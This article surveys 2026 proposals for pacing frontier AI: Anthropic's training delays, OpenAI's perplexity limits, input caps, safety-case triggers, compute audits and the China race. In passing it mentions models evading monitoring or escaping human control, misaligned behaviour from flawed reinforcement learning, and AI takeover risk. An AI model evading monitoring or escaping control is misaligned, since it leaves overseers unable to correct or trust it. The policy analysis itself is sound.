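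Anthropic has also slowed itself down a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.) Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work.

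Anthropic had called for a slowdown earlier, days after filing confidentially to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw that call as a possible business strategy. Delaying a product is harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay is, but outsiders can't tell when the training would otherwise have started.

### OpenAI's proposal and the trouble with perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

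Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In general:

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *p*)

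Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. For a perplexity of 4, the loss is about 1.39.

OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large dataset, and that other training methods mainly harness that intelligence. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of roughly 2, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a set milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading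 their written reasoning.

This is an if-then commitment with an unusually general trigger. Company safety policies mostly cover particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A limit on general ability could catch a danger that these policies miss because nobody thought to test for it.

Companies may have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models, measured on text from the company's own codebase, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.7 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

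Kaplan welcomed the idea of a shared measure but thought that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

- **It misses later training.** Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
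- **Companies could game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- **It could encourage a riskier method.** If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

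Laws based on computing power also have the first two drawbacks. The third is worse because the rule could increase the danger as well as fail to catch it.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models are equally unsure about a word, each with a total loss of 1.2. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while a model that splits it into two averages 0.6 and so looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for, which seems right, since companies could measure loss per character.

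Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but some are harder to make accurately, so companies would have more to dispute.

OpenAI's proposal is still a sketch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education blogger Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is a little unfair to a first proposal, but the limits won't restrain anyone until companies agree on a number.

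### How much delay would each limit buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of Amodei's measures and of a stricter alternative. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies cap the computing power they use for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) and shift the rest to serving customers and to safety research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
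|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before a new model may assist AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid self-improvement |

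The waiting period delays progress by only a few months because a company's staff keep doing research with the previous model while they wait. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. That loss grows as AI does more of the work, which probably explains why the later milestone is delayed more.

The delay to pretraining slows progress the least, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks and the late training run benefits from what they learned. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang". It could lead to a sudden burst of progress once training resumes, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime.

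Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and commercially it may be, because a competitor could release a better model first. The delay does little to slow AI as a whole. But Anthropic mainly wanted better security and alignment work, and six weeks may be enough to improve those.

All these figures are uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods are medians from wide ranges. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's rule covers only significant improvements, so it would probably have a smaller effect. Lifland also thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Larsen and Dean describe their one-year figure as rough.

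The estimates also depend on the group's view that AI will soon do most AI research. If models help less than the group expects, a company will lose less by waiting to use a new one. The group also wants a much stricter slowdown than Anthropic does, which is another reason to treat the estimates with some caution, though Lifland calls the longer wait helpful.

In September, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. By these estimates, his waiting period would provide less than half a year, and Anthropic's version would provide about a month at most. Of the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to providing the time he wanted.

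### Should a company have to fail a safety case first?

The cap and the waiting period both limit the inputs to AI research, regardless of how anyone judges a particular model. The main alternative is a limit triggered by a failed safety case. A company that can't convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control must halt development until it can.

Requiring safety cases sounds fairer because only companies that can't show their models are safe would have to stop. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this would stop them too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is might find the brakes weaker than expected.

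He also thinks auditors would end up approving dangerous models. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to say yes. Companies would then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic's August report gives this worry some support, because an auditor with the power to halt development could have cited that verdict to defend either halting or continuing.

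Westover has several smaller objections. Auditors who rely on judgement may favour one company over another. A firm might avoid tests that could reveal bad behaviour. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. An undeployed model can still be dangerous if someone steals it.

He would rather limit inputs immediately. One of his options is to ban using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another is to cap computing power for that research at 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026, or even zero.

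Input limits are crude, however. They treat careful and careless companies alike, so a company can't earn more computing power by improving its safeguards. They can also restrict harmless or useful work. Larsen and Dean would count any research that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer. Research on reliability often does both, so the cap would discourage some of the work the slowdown is supposed to make time for. Larsen and Dean admit their definition has many difficult edge cases. A narrower definition would spare more safety research but make it easier for companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

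Customers might do quite well under a cap, at least at first. In an illustration from Larsen and Dean, the share of a company's computing power spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% under the cap, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research rises from 4% to 11%. People would get more use out of existing models but wait longer for better ones, so they would lose whatever benefits depend on those.

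A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power can also loosen as that power grows. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a company that cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing power would be back to its original amount of that research in just over a year. Westover's 10% cap avoids this because it refers to spending at a fixed date, but it would get tighter every year relative to what the company could otherwise do.

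The two approaches work better together. A short wait or a moderate cap could apply to everyone from the start, and a company that failed to make a convincing safety case would have to wait longer. The fixed limit would still slow companies down if the auditors were too lenient. Amodei's plan roughly does this, with a minimum wait and a government power to block dangerous training. He hopes that a well-defined process can prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor.

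### How could anyone check?

Nearly all of these limits require outsiders to know what a company does with its computers. Larsen and Dean suggest a system of verified disclosures with three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses. They convert the time on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much computing power was idle.
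3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

An auditor has to confirm that the logged jobs are what the company claims and that the log covers all of the company's computers. If a company used the full 15% of its computing power that a cap allowed for capabilities research, and secretly used another 5% on unlogged computers, it would exceed the cap by a third.

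Lifland argues that even a waiting period needs this kind of verification. Auditors would have to check that no internal job was running the new model. They would also have to check that the company hadn't released the model to the public and then used the research it did outside the company, or used a competitor's new model instead. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work, since they would already have access to internal systems.

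A company could set up these disclosures without slowing down, so they should appeal to people who want governments to be able to act but aren't yet convinced that they should. Larsen and Dean published their plan quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail, so a trial at one company would be a sensible start.

### Would China catch up?

President Trump and the Chinese government rejected the September calls for a slowdown, but they may still cooperate on a smaller measure. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help officials trust each other's accounts of an accident, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down.

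According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to agree. Amodei now seems more willing to start with the US. He responds to worries about China by arguing that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can also restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act.

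Westover puts the American lead at several months. He thinks it is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress comes from following American work. If the US slowed down, China would slow down somewhat too. Lifland accepts that the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks are necessary. He wants the US to pause at once and use the time to negotiate with China. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

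*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed argument that the US could slow down without losing its advantage over China. Parrack argues that this advantage is mainly in computing power, where the US leads by about nine to one, and that the lead would take years to close. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the US has nine. If China uses half a unit for research and the US matches it, the US has 8.5 units left for other work and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The US could then run far more AI workers than China across its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better.

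Parrack adds that rushing has already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall. It would also give American companies time to improve their security. If they don't improve it, a foreign government could steal much of their lead.

The nine-to-one figure is too high for a race between individual companies. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Those numbers fit a rule that research speed grows with the square root of computing power.

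That rule gives a rough idea of how much the 15% cap would slow research. If the Chinese lab uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the capped American lab would have about 18% less computing power for this research than its rival, and its research would be about 9% slower. A three-month lead would then last more than two years. On these numbers, Parrack's conclusion holds even under quite a strict cap.

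Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. China might pool its computing power while the US couldn't, export controls on chips might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident. Pooling alone could be enough. If the Chinese lab in the example had only a third of China's AI computing power and the government gave it the rest, it would do research almost twice as fast as the capped American lab and erase the three-month lead in less than four months.

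A cap that lasted for years would therefore need an exception, such as permission to speed up if a rival came close. The exception would reassure people who worry about China, but it would have the same weakness as the companies' own policies, which let them take fewer precautions when a competitor is careless. An independent agency would at least judge how close the rival was more credibly than a company that wanted to speed up.

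American companies also have to trust one another. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In June, *Scientific American* quoted someone as saying that Elon Musk would never slow down. By September Musk had publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that is much easier than accepting a cap.

### What would people do with the time?

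Amodei thought the early pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

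This is a good argument for slowing down now and not earlier, but it may also apply later. If the worst alignment problems appear only in models more capable than today's, as Scher and colleagues expect, another year with today's models might not reveal them. Amodei would presumably answer that researchers can learn a lot at each step if the steps are slow enough. A waiting period fits that idea better than a single long pause, because it gives researchers some time with every new model.

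People who want to slow down disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says little about needing China's agreement. Mowshowitz describes this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough, and doubts it. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to establish a longer-lasting policy.

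Someone who agrees with Amodei can see a few extra months as a useful part of the solution. In Lifland's view, those months are useful mainly if they lead to an agreement that gains more time.

Companies could use even a short delay to secure their model weights, set up the disclosures and fix the flawed training environments that Anthropic has identified. But three extra months would barely help a hospital that needs eight years to change its encryption, or an agency that needs years to hire specialists.

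Slowing the frontier doesn't automatically help defenders either. They benefit from the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which could shrink if the leading companies slowed down while others caught up. Suppose a capability would normally appear in January and become widely available in July. If a slowdown delays its first appearance until April but other developers still reach it in July, the buffer shrinks from six months to three.

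Defenders would still have the same total time before July, but less of it with a working example to study. They would gain time only if the followers also slowed down or the leaders shared early results with defenders. A limit on the frontier would therefore protect hospitals and software maintainers better if defenders also got early access, as in Project Glasswing, and the money to use it.
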